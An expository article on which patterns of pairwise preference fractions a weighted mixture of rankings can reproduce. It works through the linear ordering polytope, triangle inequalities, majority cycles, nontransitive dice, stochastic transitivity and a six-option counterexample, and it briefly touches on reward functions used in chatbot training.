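# Which patterns of crowd preference can a mixture of rankings reproduce?

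## What does it mean for rankings to reproduce a crowd's preferences?

A common way to collect preferences is pairwise comparison, in which people look at two options at a time and pick the one they like better. Psychologists use it with gambles, voting theorists with candidates, and chatbot developers with pairs of responses to the same prompt. The results form a table showing what fraction of the crowd prefers one option to the other in each pair. For example, 70% might prefer A to B, 80% B to C, and 80% A to C. Some tables could have come from people who each had a consistent ranking of all the options from best to worst, and others could not. Since the 1950s, psychologists, economists and operations researchers have been working out what distinguishes the two kinds.

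A mixture of rankings can reproduce the table above. Suppose five people in a crowd of ten rank the options A, B, C (best first), three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, A, B. Then seven of the ten put A above B (the five and the two), and eight put B above C (the five and the three). The same eight put A above C.

Some vocabulary makes this general. An *option* is any one of the n things that people compare. The *preference fraction* p(a,b) is the share of the crowd that prefers option a to option b, and since everybody picks one or the other, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. A *pattern* is the full table of preference fractions, with one entry for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs. A *ranking* is a strict order of all n options, without ties. A *mixture* is a finite set of rankings with weights that are never negative and that sum to one; a ranking with positive weight is a *component* of the mixture.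 If w(R) is the weight of ranking R, the mixture produces the pattern

p(a,b) = the sum of w(R) over all rankings R in which a stands above b.

A pattern is *realizable* if some mixture produces it exactly. In *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, Sprumont (2024) calls a pattern a *fractional tournament* and a realizable pattern *rationalizable*.

(Reproducing a pattern is a weaker thing than recovering the crowd behind it. Weights of 0.6 on A, B, C, 0.2 on B, A, C, 0.1 on C, A, B and 0.1 on C, B, A give the same 70%, 80% and 80%, with a different set of people.)

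### Rankings as points in space

The arithmetic becomes geometry once each ranking is a list of zeros and ones. Go through the pairs in a fixed order and write 1 if the first option of the pair is above the second, 0 if it is below. For the ten people above:

| Ranking | Weight | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
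| Weighted average | | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The bottom row is the pattern. Each entry in it is the weighted average of the zeros and ones above it, which equals the total weight of the rankings that have a 1 in that column. This matches the formula for p(a,b).

Some lists of zeros and ones do not come from a ranking. With three options, there are eight possible lists and only six rankings. The two left over are (1, 1, 0), in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and its reverse, (0, 0, 1). With four or more options, most lists do not come from a ranking. Four options give 64 lists and 24 rankings, and five give 1,024 lists and 120 rankings.

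We can treat each list as a point with one coordinate per pair. A *convex combination* of points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The convex combinations of two points fill the line segment between them, those of three points (not in a line) fill a triangle, and those of any finite set of points fill a solid with flat sides, called a *polytope*. Its *corners* are the points that are not averages of other points in it.

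The *linear ordering polytope* is the set of all weighted averages of rankings. A pattern is realizable if it is such an average, so the polytope contains exactly the realizable patterns. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) states the equivalence in this form, and Sprumont states it in terms of voting.

Every ranking is a corner of the polytope because its list contains only zeros and ones. An average of numbers between 0 and 1 can equal 1 only if all of them are 1, and can equal 0 only if all of them are 0, so such a list is never an average of other points in the polytope. There are n! rankings (n × (n−1) × … × 1), so there are n! corners.

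The dimension is n(n−1)/2, one for each pair. It could in principle have been lower, since a polytope can lie flat inside its space as a triangle does on a table. But take any ranking and swap two neighbours in it. The new ranking's list differs from the old one in a single entry, the one for the swapped pair. Any two options are neighbours in some ranking, so the polytope extends along every axis and is not flat. The corners multiply much faster than the dimensions do: five options give 120 corners in 10 dimensions, and eight give 40,320 corners in 28. (No single pattern needs anything like that many components.)

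For three options, the eight lists are the corners of a cube. The linear ordering polytope is what remains after two straight cuts remove the corners (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each of the cube's six square sides loses one corner and becomes a triangle, and each cut leaves a new triangle. These eight triangles are the *facets*, the flat outer faces of the highest dimension. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) gives the same count for three options. The two new triangles correspond to two conditions called the triangle inequalities, and the other six correspond to the requirement that each fraction lie between 0 and 1.

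Facets give a second description of the polytope. Each facet has a linear inequality, and a point is in the polytope exactly when it satisfies all of these inequalities. We can therefore prove that a pattern is realizable by giving a mixture that produces it, or prove that it is not by finding one linear inequality that every ranking satisfies and the pattern violates. One is enough because a linear inequality that holds for every ranking also holds for every average of rankings. The corners are easy to list in principle, and nearly all the difficulty of the subject lies in the facets.

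### Random utilities and reward functions

Economists and psychologists often encounter these patterns through the *random utility model*. In this model, each option has a utility, a number for how good it is, which varies at random between occasions or people. The chooser takes the option with the higher utility at that moment. The utilities are jointly random, so they may depend on one another (people who give A a high number may tend to give C a low one). The version relevant here also assumes that exact ties have probability zero.

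This looks more general than a mixture of rankings, because utilities can be any real numbers. For pairwise choices it isn't. Each draw of utilities sorts the options from highest to lowest, and that is a ranking. Lump together all the draws that sort the options in the same way, and let their total probability be the weight of that ranking. The probability that a has a higher utility than b is then the total weight of the rankings with a above b. To go in the other direction, start with a mixture, draw a ranking according to the weights, and give its top option utility n, the next n−1, and so on down to 1. Both routes preserve every preference fraction, so the two models have the same set of patterns. (Usage varies between fields. According to Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, economists use "random utility model" for distributions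 over strict rankings, while psychologists often put other kinds of order in their place.)

A more recent version comes from training chatbots. A *reward function* scores each response to a prompt, and developers tune the chatbot toward responses that score well. Normally one reward function is used for everybody, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted set of them. The goal is *pairwise calibration*, which means that the weighted share of reward functions scoring one response above another matches the share of human annotators who prefer it. For a given prompt, a reward function without tied scores is a list of utilities that ranks the responses, so a weighted set of reward functions is a mixture of rankings. Halpern and colleagues use this in one of their proofs, where the fractions that a distribution over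 reward functions can match exactly, for a single prompt with finitely many responses, form the linear ordering polytope. They treat the ban on ties as a minor assumption, since in a continuous family of reward functions almost any small change of the parameters breaks a tie.

The equivalence holds only if the family of reward functions can produce every ranking. A family that could score responses only by length would allow two orders, longest first and shortest first, and could reproduce only the patterns on the line segment between those two corners. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator's preferences match those of some reward function. With many prompts, a reward function ranks the responses to each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own polytope.

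A mixture of rankings differs from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training a reward model. In the Bradley–Terry model, a single list of scores can produce fractions strictly between 0 and 1, because the probability of preferring a to b is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. In a mixture, each reward function always ranks the higher-scoring response first, however small the margin, so a fraction such as 70% arises only when different reward functions rank the two responses differently.

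### A crowd, or one person on different days

So far the weights have been shares of a population in which each person has a fixed ranking. They can also describe one person whose ranking varies. In Davis-Stober and colleagues' model, an experimenter interviews a decision maker repeatedly, and each answer reflects the ranking that person has drawn at the time. The preference fraction is then the long-run frequency of an answer.

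*On the Multiplicative Inequality* (McCausland and Marley, 2024) recounts an example from Corbin and Marley (1974). A researcher is considering candidates x, y and z for a post that is equally likely to be for a graduate student or a research assistant. The researcher ranks them x, y, z as students and z, y, x as assistants, so every preference fraction is one half. The formula for p(a,b) is the same for a department in which half the members hold the first ranking and half hold the second. The department therefore has the same pattern, and no amount of pairwise data of this kind could tell the two cases apart.

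A person like this can give answers that form a circle without ever having a circular preference. While the post is for a student, they choose x over y and y over z. Once it has become an assistant's post, they choose z over x. A crowd's answers can also form a circle when different people answer the questions about different pairs. A circle in a handful of answers is therefore no evidence against a mixture of rankings, and the test has to be based on the fractions.

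### What the definitions assume

So far, we have assumed that nobody is indifferent between two options and nobody may abstain, so p(a,b) and p(b,a) sum to one. Real surveys often break these assumptions. If "no preference" is an allowed answer, the sum can fall below one, and strict rankings are no longer the natural components of the mixture. Davis-Stober and colleagues also study weak orders (rankings that may have ties), semiorders (in which a person registers a difference in utility only above a fixed threshold) and interval orders (in which the threshold depends on the option). Each type has its own polytope. Doignon and Rexhep note that these polytopes contain the linear ordering polytope and have n(n−1) dimensions, twice as many as it has, because p(b,a) no longer follows from p(a,b).

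Sprumont observes that in secret ballots on pairs of alternatives, some voters cast no valid vote, and the fractions leave them out. Sprumont adds that a complete table requires a vote on every pair, which does not happen in practice.

The definitions also assume that the same crowd compares every pair. Suppose a polling firm asks about A and B in one town, where everybody prefers A; about B and C in a second town, where everybody prefers B; and about C and A in a third, where everybody prefers C. Every respondent may have a consistent ranking, but the combined table is (1, 1, 0), one of the two corners of the cube that no mixture reproduces. Random samples from a single population avoid this problem, though each observed fraction still has sampling error, and a realizable pattern near the boundary can yield data just outside the polytope. For one person questioned over time, the weights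 must stay the same for every pair. If the researcher's chance of needing a student depended on which two candidates were under discussion, the model would not apply.

### Where the question came from

Doignon, Fiorini and Joret's *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* (2005) traces the problem to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1953 and to H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak in 1960. Guilbaud's paper was about a difficulty in the theory of risk, and is listed in the bibliography of Bouyaux's *Préférences et rationalité stochastiques* (1990) under a colloquium in Paris in May 1952. Block and Marschak first circulated *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* in 1959 as a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation at Yale, and it appeared in a Stanford volume the next year. They introduced random utility models and showed that in many cases these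 are equivalent to random orderings. Marschak also published another paper in 1960, on the constraints on binary choices.

In 1977 Nimrod Megiddo turned the problem into a search for the facets of a polytope, which psychologists came to call the binary choice polytope. Operations researchers came to the same polytope through the linear ordering problem, in which each ordered pair of options is given a number and the goal is to find the ranking whose ordered pairs have the largest total. Each ranking is a corner of the polytope, and some corner always attains the maximum, so knowing the facets helps a computer find it. Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt studied the polytope for this purpose in 1985.

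Doignon and colleagues write that it took some time for people to realize that the two polytopes were the same, and they point to a 1992 paper by Reinhard Suck. The title of Fishburn's 1992 survey, *Induced binary probabilities and the linear ordering polytope*, refers to both lines of work. By then the two fields had already duplicated each other's results. Michèle Cohen and Jean-Claude Falmagne had found a large family of facets in a 1978 working paper, and Grötschel's group found the same family independently.

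Also in 1978, Falmagne solved a related problem, in which the data include how often people pick each option from every possible subset, not just from pairs. A distribution over rankings could have produced such data exactly when they satisfy an explicit list of inequalities. For pairs alone, which give less information, no one has such a list for every n, and Doignon and colleagues see little hope of a complete one.

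## Which patterns over three options are possible, and can they be cyclic?

For three options, a pattern is realizable exactly when it satisfies both triangle inequalities. Some realizable patterns contain a *majority cycle*, a loop of options in which more than half of the crowd prefers each option to the next. Other patterns violate one of the inequalities even though their majority preferences are consistent with a single ranking.

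### The triangle inequality

Three options a, b and c can be compared in a loop: a over b, b over c, and c over a. A ranking can't agree with all three comparisons, because a would then be above itself, and it can't disagree with all three, because the reversed comparisons also form a loop. Every ranking therefore agrees with either one or two of them. Writing each ranking from top to bottom, abc, bca and cab agree with two comparisons each, and acb, bac and cba agree with one each.

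The sum p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) is the average number of steps that a member of the crowd agrees with. An average of ones and twos lies between 1 and 2, so

1 ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2.

Because p(c,a) = 1 − p(a,c), the upper bound is the same as

p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1,

which is the *triangle inequality*. The lower bound is the triangle inequality for the loop in the opposite direction. It can also take the form p(a,c) ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c), and this explains the name: in geometry, the distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, credit the inequality to Marschak's 1960 paper, among others.

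(The sum also reveals something about the crowd. It exceeds 1 by exactly the share of people who hold abc, bca or cab, whichever mixture is behind the pattern.)

This shows that a realizable pattern must satisfy the two inequalities. The cube shows that they are also sufficient, this time with p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) as the coordinates. The two corners that are not rankings are now (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the inequalities cut them off along the planes where the coordinates sum to 2 and 1, respectively. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) uses the same encoding, with −1 in place of 0.

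A corner of the remaining solid is either a corner of the cube or a point where one of the planes crosses an edge. Along an edge, two coordinates are fixed at 0 or 1 and the third changes. On either plane, all three sum to a whole number, so the changing coordinate must also be a whole number, which puts the point at an end of the edge. The cuts therefore create no new corners. The remaining solid has exactly six corners, the lists of zeros and ones that sum to 1 or 2, and these are the six rankings. Every point in the solid is a weighted average of its corners, so every pattern that satisfies the two inequalities comes from a mixture.

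### Two advisors

Regenwetter and colleagues open their paper with a story about a doctoral student, Jim, who offers his advisor a choice of two places each time they meet. She picks the alumni center (a) over the business library (b) in 20 of 30 choices, the library over the coffee shop (c) in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. Jim doubts her rationality and thinks of switching to Bob's advisor, who chose a over b in 90% of cases, b over c in 90%, and a over c in 70%.

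Jim's advisor explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches next to the alumni center on Mondays, next to the library on Wednesdays and across the street from the coffee shop on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the places rank abc on Mondays, bca on Wednesdays and cab on Fridays. Each step of the loop holds on 2/3 of the days, so the three fractions sum to 2, the most that a mixture allows.

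If we replace the three days with three voters, this is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences still form a cycle.

Bob's advisor cannot be choosing in this way, whatever the timetable or choice of classrooms. Whenever a is not above c, at least one of "a over b" and "b over c" must fail. Each fails in 10% of cases, so at least one fails in at most 20%, and a must be above c in at least 80%. The actual figure is 70%. The bound is an instance of the triangle inequality, 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

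Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that if anyone's rationality is in doubt, it is that of Bob's advisor. This follows only if each of Bob's choices matches his ranking at that moment. Bob might instead always rank the places abc but mistakenly pick the lower-ranked one in 10% of choices between a and b, 10% between b and c, and 30% between a and c. These errors would produce the same fractions from a single unchanging ranking. The error pattern would be odd, though, because one would expect the fewest mistakes between a and c, which are furthest apart in his ranking.

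### Building a mixture for a cyclic pattern

The majorities in a cycle need not all be 2/3. For example, p(a,b) = 0.70, p(b,c) = 0.65 and p(c,a) = 0.60 also form a cycle. Their sum is 1.95, just under the limit of 2, so a mixture of rankings can reproduce them.

Each ranking in the loop's own direction must have a minimum weight. The argument about Bob's advisor shows that at least 0.70 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.35 of the crowd must hold both "a over b" and "b over c". Only abc has both, so its weight is at least 0.35. In the same way, bca must have weight at least 0.65 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.25, and cab at least 0.60 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.30.

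These weights use up 0.90 of the crowd, and they give 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55 for the three steps. Each fraction is 0.05 short, and 0.10 of the crowd is left over. Now split the leftover evenly between any ranking and its reverse. Of two opposite rankings, exactly one agrees with any given step, so each fraction gains 0.05. Choosing bca and its reverse, acb, gives this mixture:

| Ranking | Weight | a over b | b over c | c over a |
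|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bca | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cab | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| acb | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The recipe works for every cyclic pattern within the limit. If s is the sum of the three fractions, the minimum weights add up to 2s − 3. That leaves 4 − 2s of the crowd, which is non-negative exactly when s ≤ 2. A loop of three 70% majorities has s = 2.1. It would need at least 40% of the crowd to hold each of abc, bca and cab, which adds up to 120%.

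At s = 2, the mixture must consist entirely of abc, bca and cab. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) analyse this case in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, where annotators compare responses from a language model. The annotators are of three types, one for each ranking, in any proportions. Only the bca type prefers b to a, so p(a,b) is 1 minus that type's share, and the other two fractions follow in the same way. The majorities form a cycle whenever each type makes up less than half of the annotators.

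The types need not be close to equal in size. With 49% abc, 2% bca and 49% cab, the fractions are 0.98, 0.51 and 0.51. A near-unanimous preference can therefore be part of a majority cycle, but only if the other two majorities are slim. The three majorities cannot all be large at once.

### Longer loops

In a cycle of k options, a majority ranks each option above the next and the last above the first. No single ranking agrees with all k of these preferences, because the option it puts lowest cannot be above the next one in the cycle. The fractions of the mixture that agree with each preference therefore sum to at most k − 1. Their average is at most (k−1)/k, so the weakest majority in the cycle is too.

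This ceiling can be reached. Repeatedly moving the top option of any ranking of the k options to the bottom gives k rotations. Each step of the loop fails in only one rotation, the one that puts that step's two options at opposite ends. If each rotation has weight 1/k, every fraction in the loop equals (k−1)/k. Four options can therefore form a loop of 75% majorities, and ten options one of 90% majorities. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, stated the bound in terms of random variables and called it very easy to show.

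When the whole pattern is known, the triangle inequalities imply the bound on long loops. For four options, adding p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1 to p(a,c) + p(c,d) − p(a,d) ≤ 1 cancels the p(a,c) terms and gives the bound of 3 on the loop a, b, c, d. Each extra option in the loop requires one more triangle inequality.

If a survey asks only about the k pairs around the loop, there are no other fractions to put into a triangle inequality, and the condition is that the k fractions sum to between 1 and k − 1. This condition is also sufficient, because any list of k zeros and ones, other than all zeros or all ones, agrees with some ranking, and the argument about the edges of the cube works in k dimensions. The two corners that the condition cuts off take up 2/k! of the cube, which is a third for three options, a twelfth for four and a sixtieth for five. A long loop of comparisons on its own is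 therefore very weak evidence against a mixture. When the survey covers every pair, the triangle inequalities are sufficient for up to five options but not for six or more.

### Nontransitive dice

Dice can also form a loop, though a more limited one. For example, suppose three dice each have three equally likely faces, with 1, 5 and 9 on A, 2, 6 and 7 on B, and 3, 4 and 8 on C. Then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each in five of the nine possible rolls. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) traces this set to a paper by Moon and Moser. *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2013) reports that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła pointed out the general phenomenon earlier, in a short 1959 note that did not mention dice.

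Each die is an option, and the number it shows is its utility at that moment. A roll of all three ranks them, so this is a random utility model and its fractions satisfy the triangle inequality. It is a special case because the utilities are *independent*, meaning that the number on one die gives no information about the others. For Jim's advisor, one utility gives a lot of information about the others, since the place she is close to determines how far she is from the other two.

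Independence shrinks the set of possible patterns. Trybuła worked out the exact condition for three options in the early 1960s, and Reinhard Suck found it again independently. For a majority cycle, as Vuksanovic and Hildebrand show, it reduces to

smallest fraction + (product of the other two) ≤ 1.

In this form, the triangle inequality would be

smallest fraction + (sum of the other two − 1) ≤ 1.

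If the other two fractions are y and z, the product yz is larger than y + z − 1 by (1 − y)(1 − z), so Trybuła's condition is stricter unless one of the fractions is 1. The pattern with 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 fails it because 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 1.055, which is more than 1. If all three fractions equal t, the condition is t + t² ≤ 1, which holds only when t is at most (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Independent utilities therefore cannot produce a loop of three 2/3 majorities.

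With four dice, 2/3 becomes possible. The statistician Bradley Efron designed a set, which Martin Gardner popularized in 1970. Its faces are 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 on the first die; 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 on the second; 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 on the third; and six 3s on the fourth. Each die after the first beats the one before it with probability 2/3, and the first beats the fourth with the same probability. No set of four independent utilities does better. For k options, the ceiling on the weakest majority is

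1 − 1/(4 cos²(π/(k+2))),

which approaches 3/4 as the loop gets longer, while the ceiling for mixtures in general approaches 1.

| Options in the loop | Ceiling for any mixture | Ceiling for independent utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.732 |

Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, recounts that Trybuła gave the general formula for the ceiling only implicitly in 1965, that Bogdanov published the closed form in Russian in 2010, and that Komisarski confirmed it geometrically in 2021. Rooney then proved that for every rational probability above 1/2 and up to the ceiling, there is a set of dice with equally likely faces in which each die beats the next, and the last beats the first, with exactly that probability. Such dice can only have rational winning probabilities,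 and the ceiling is rational only for four dice. Efron's four dice reach it exactly, but three dice can only get arbitrarily close to their ceiling of about 0.618.

*Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤᵈ* (2026) gives a recent example of a cycle, built by counting within randomly shifted windows on periodic arrangements in four-dimensional space. The three counts have the same average, yet each beats the next in a cycle, with probabilities 132/256, 131/256 and 129/256.

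*Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* restates both of Usiskin's ceilings and suggests using the one that assumes independence, 0.618, to interpret sincere votes. That ceiling is too strict for a crowd that judges every option, because people's views of one option often predict their views of another, and a mixture of rankings allows this. Condorcet's three voters, for example, are sincere and have majorities of 2/3.

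### Realizability and stochastic transitivity

A more familiar test of consistency is *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires p(a,c) to be at least 1/2 whenever p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2. Leaving exact ties aside, this means that the majorities never form a cycle. The condition suits a person who has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes less than half of the time on every pair. A mixture instead allows the ranking to vary and assumes no mistakes.

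Neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. Jim's advisor has a realizable pattern that violates weak stochastic transitivity, while Bob's has a pattern that satisfies it but is not realizable. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) also notes that the two conditions are independent in this sense. They differ because weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which side of 1/2 each fraction falls, whereas the triangle inequality depends on the fractions' sizes. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that weak stochastic transitivity does not distinguish a probability of 0.500001 from a probability of 1.

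The cube shows how much the two conditions overlap. Each corner that the triangle inequalities cut off has a volume of 1/6, so 2/3 of the cube is realizable. A majority cycle requires all three coordinates to be above 1/2 or all three below, which happens in two of the eight small cubes that make up the whole, or 1/4 of the volume. Within the small cube where all the fractions are above 1/2, write each as 1/2 plus an excess. The sum is at most 2 only if the three excesses add up to at most 1/2, and this holds in 1/6 of the small cube. By symmetry the same goes for the opposite one. In twenty-fourths of the whole cube:

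| | Realizable | Not realizable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No majority cycle | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Majority cycle | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 24 |

Thus 5/6 of the patterns without a cycle are realizable, compared with 1/6 of those with one. Whether a pattern has a cycle is therefore a fairly good but imperfect guide to whether it is realizable.

Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculated that independent utilities can produce 62.8% of the cube. They put cycles in one direction at 1.12% of the cube, compared with 1/48, or 2.08%, for mixtures in general. Assuming independence therefore excludes about 6% of the patterns that mixtures can produce, but nearly half of the cyclic ones.

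Cyclic patterns take up one sixteenth (6.25%) of the realizable region's volume, but real crowds do not spread evenly over the cube. If each member of a large crowd picks one of the six rankings at random, the chance of a majority cycle is about 8.8%. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* credits the first calculation of this kind to Guilbaud in 1952. The calculation gives the three steps of the loop values u, v and w, each +1 if the majority agrees with the step and −1 if it disagrees. Then (1 + uv + vw + wu)/4 equals 1 when all three values are the same, which means a cycle, and 0 otherwise. One person's answers to any two steps have a correlation of −1/3. For a large crowd, this makes the average of each product about −0.216, so the average of the formula, which is the chance of a cycle, is about 0.088.

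Psychologists and economists also use two stricter kinds of stochastic transitivity. Suppose again that p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* then requires p(a,c) to be at least the smaller of the two, and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the larger. (He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, use a slightly tighter version of the moderate condition, which allows p(a,c) to equal the smaller fraction only if all three are equal. No finite set of data can tell the two versions apart.) The table gives the lowest value of p(a,c) that each condition allows:

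| p(a,b) and p(b,c) | Triangle inequality | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The triangle inequality requires less than weak stochastic transitivity when p(a,b) + p(b,c) is below 1.5, and more when the sum is above 1.5. It never requires more than moderate stochastic transitivity, because no fraction exceeds 1 and so p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1 is never larger than the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c). The lower bound on the loop holds automatically, because p(a,b) and p(b,c) already sum to at least 1. Every pattern over three options that satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity is therefore realizable, as is every pattern that satisfies the strong condition, which implies the moderate one.

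The moderate and strong conditions both exclude many patterns that mixtures can produce. If the majorities follow the order a, b, c, the three fractions p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) can come in six orders of size, all with the same volume. The moderate condition excludes the two orders in which p(a,c) is the smallest, and the strong condition keeps only the two in which it is the largest. Since 3/4 of the cube has no majority cycle, the moderate condition allows 1/2 of the whole cube and the strong condition allows 1/4. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong condition and is even narrower. It uses a single list of scores, so any two of the fractions determine the third, and its patterns form a surface with no volume.

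An example from Leonard Savage, recounted by He and Natenzon, shows why the strong condition often fails. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper then brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child would certainly take it over the plain bicycle, but still hesitates between it and the pony. In a crowd version of the example, all the children prefer the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, and half would rather have a pony than the plain bicycle. Under the strong condition, every child would have to prefer the bicycle with the bell to the pony. Under a mixture of rankings, only at least half must, and more than half do if a few children rank the pony between the two bicycles.

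Song and colleagues tested 20 language models with the weak condition, the triangle inequality and two thresholds of their own. The first threshold requires p(a,c) to be at least 0.75 whenever p(a,b) and p(b,c) both are, and the second requires the same at 0.9. Neither threshold on its own is more demanding than the weak condition, although Song and colleagues describe them as progressively more so. For example, a loop of three 70% majorities passes both thresholds because no majority reaches 0.75, but it violates the weak condition and no mixture can reproduce it.

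Moderate stochastic transitivity guarantees that a pattern over three options comes from some mixture of rankings. The guarantee extends to five options, where the triangle inequalities are still sufficient, but not to six. He and Natenzon, adapting a 1983 example by de Souza, give a pattern over six options that satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity but that no mixture of rankings can produce.

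## Are the triangle inequalities enough when there are more options?

The triangle inequalities are enough for four or five options, but not for six or more. Dridi (1980) proved both results in *Sur les distributions binaires associées à des distributions ordinales*. With five options, we can therefore tell whether a pattern is realizable by checking two inequalities for each of the ten triples. With six, a pattern can satisfy the inequalities for all 20 triples even though no mixture of rankings can reproduce it.

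Marschak conjectured in 1960 that the triangle inequalities are sufficient for any number of options. Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta, in *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (2024), credit several papers with discovering that the inequalities are not sufficient for six options. The earliest is Megiddo's *Mixtures of order matrices and generalized order matrices* (1977), which Dridi cites. Cohen and Falmagne wrote up a counterexample in 1978, but their paper, *Random utility representation of binary choice probabilities*, was not published in a journal until 1990.

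### A counterexample with six options

Call the options u₁, u₂, u₃ and v₁, v₂, v₃. Everybody prefers each v to the two u's that have a different number, and the crowd splits evenly on every other pair. The table gives the share that prefers the row option to the column option:

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | – | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| u₂ | ½ | – | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
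| u₃ | ½ | ½ | – | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| v₁ | ½ | 1 | 1 | – | ½ | ½ |
| v₂ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | – | ½ |
| v₃ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | – |

The triangle inequalities require the three fractions around any loop of three options to sum to between 1 and 2. The sum is 1.5 for a loop of three u's or three v's. In a loop of two v's and one u, the fraction between the v's is ½. If the u shares its number with neither v, the other two fractions are 1 and 0, so the sum is 1.5. If it shares its number with one of them, the other two fractions are ½ and either 1 or 0, depending on the direction of the loop, so the sum is 2 or 1. Loops of two u's and one v work the same way. Every triangle inequality therefore holds, some with equality.

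No mixture can produce this pattern. A fraction of 1 allows no exceptions, so every component must put v₁ above u₂, v₂ above u₁, and so on for all six unanimous pairs. Suppose that a component also puts u₁ above v₁ and u₂ above v₂. Reading from top to bottom, it would then have

u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂, u₁,

with u₁ above itself. A ranking can therefore put u above v for at most one of the three numbers. It follows that p(u₁,v₁) + p(u₂,v₂) + p(u₃,v₃) is at most 1, but in the table the sum is 1.5.

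The triangle inequalities don't rule this out because they limit the three fractions only two at a time. Given the unanimous pairs, they imply that p(u₁,v₁) + p(u₂,v₂) is at most 1, and likewise for the other two combinations. Three fractions of ½ meet all three limits. But in a real crowd, no one can hold more than one of the preferences u₁ above v₁, u₂ above v₂ and u₃ above v₃, so the three groups who hold them cannot each be half of the crowd.

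Geometrically, the triangle inequalities create no new corners with three options, but they do with six, and the pattern in the table is one of those new corners.

The pattern fails even without ties. If p(u₁,v₁), p(u₂,v₂) and p(u₃,v₃) fall from 50% to 45%, a majority prefers every v to every u. The triangle inequalities still hold, and the pattern now also satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, but the three fractions sum to 1.35, which is still too high. The six-option example from He and Natenzon above shows the same thing.

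### Why the trouble starts at six

Patterns that contain only the fractions 0, ½ and 1 give a good idea of why the triangle inequalities are enough for five options. For such a pattern, the inequalities require only that if everybody prefers a to b and b to c, everybody also prefers a to c. The unanimous preferences then form a *partial order*, which is like a ranking except that it may leave some pairs undecided.

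Two rankings with a weight of ½ each reproduce the pattern if they agree on every unanimous pair and disagree on every other pair. The unanimous preferences form a partial order, and the *dimension* of a partial order is the smallest number of rankings that all agree on exactly the preferences in it. Hiraguchi, some of whose work Dridi cites, proved that a partial order on n elements has dimension at most n/2 when n is at least four. With four or five options, the dimension is therefore at most two, so two rankings are enough.

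For example, take u₃ out of the table. Half of the crowd can then rank the remaining options v₂, v₃, u₁, v₁, u₂, and the other half v₁, v₃, u₂, v₂, u₁. Both halves respect the four remaining unanimous preferences, and they disagree about everything else. With u₃ back in, the partial order has dimension three. (This argument covers only patterns made of 0, ½ and 1. Dridi's theorem covers all fractions.)

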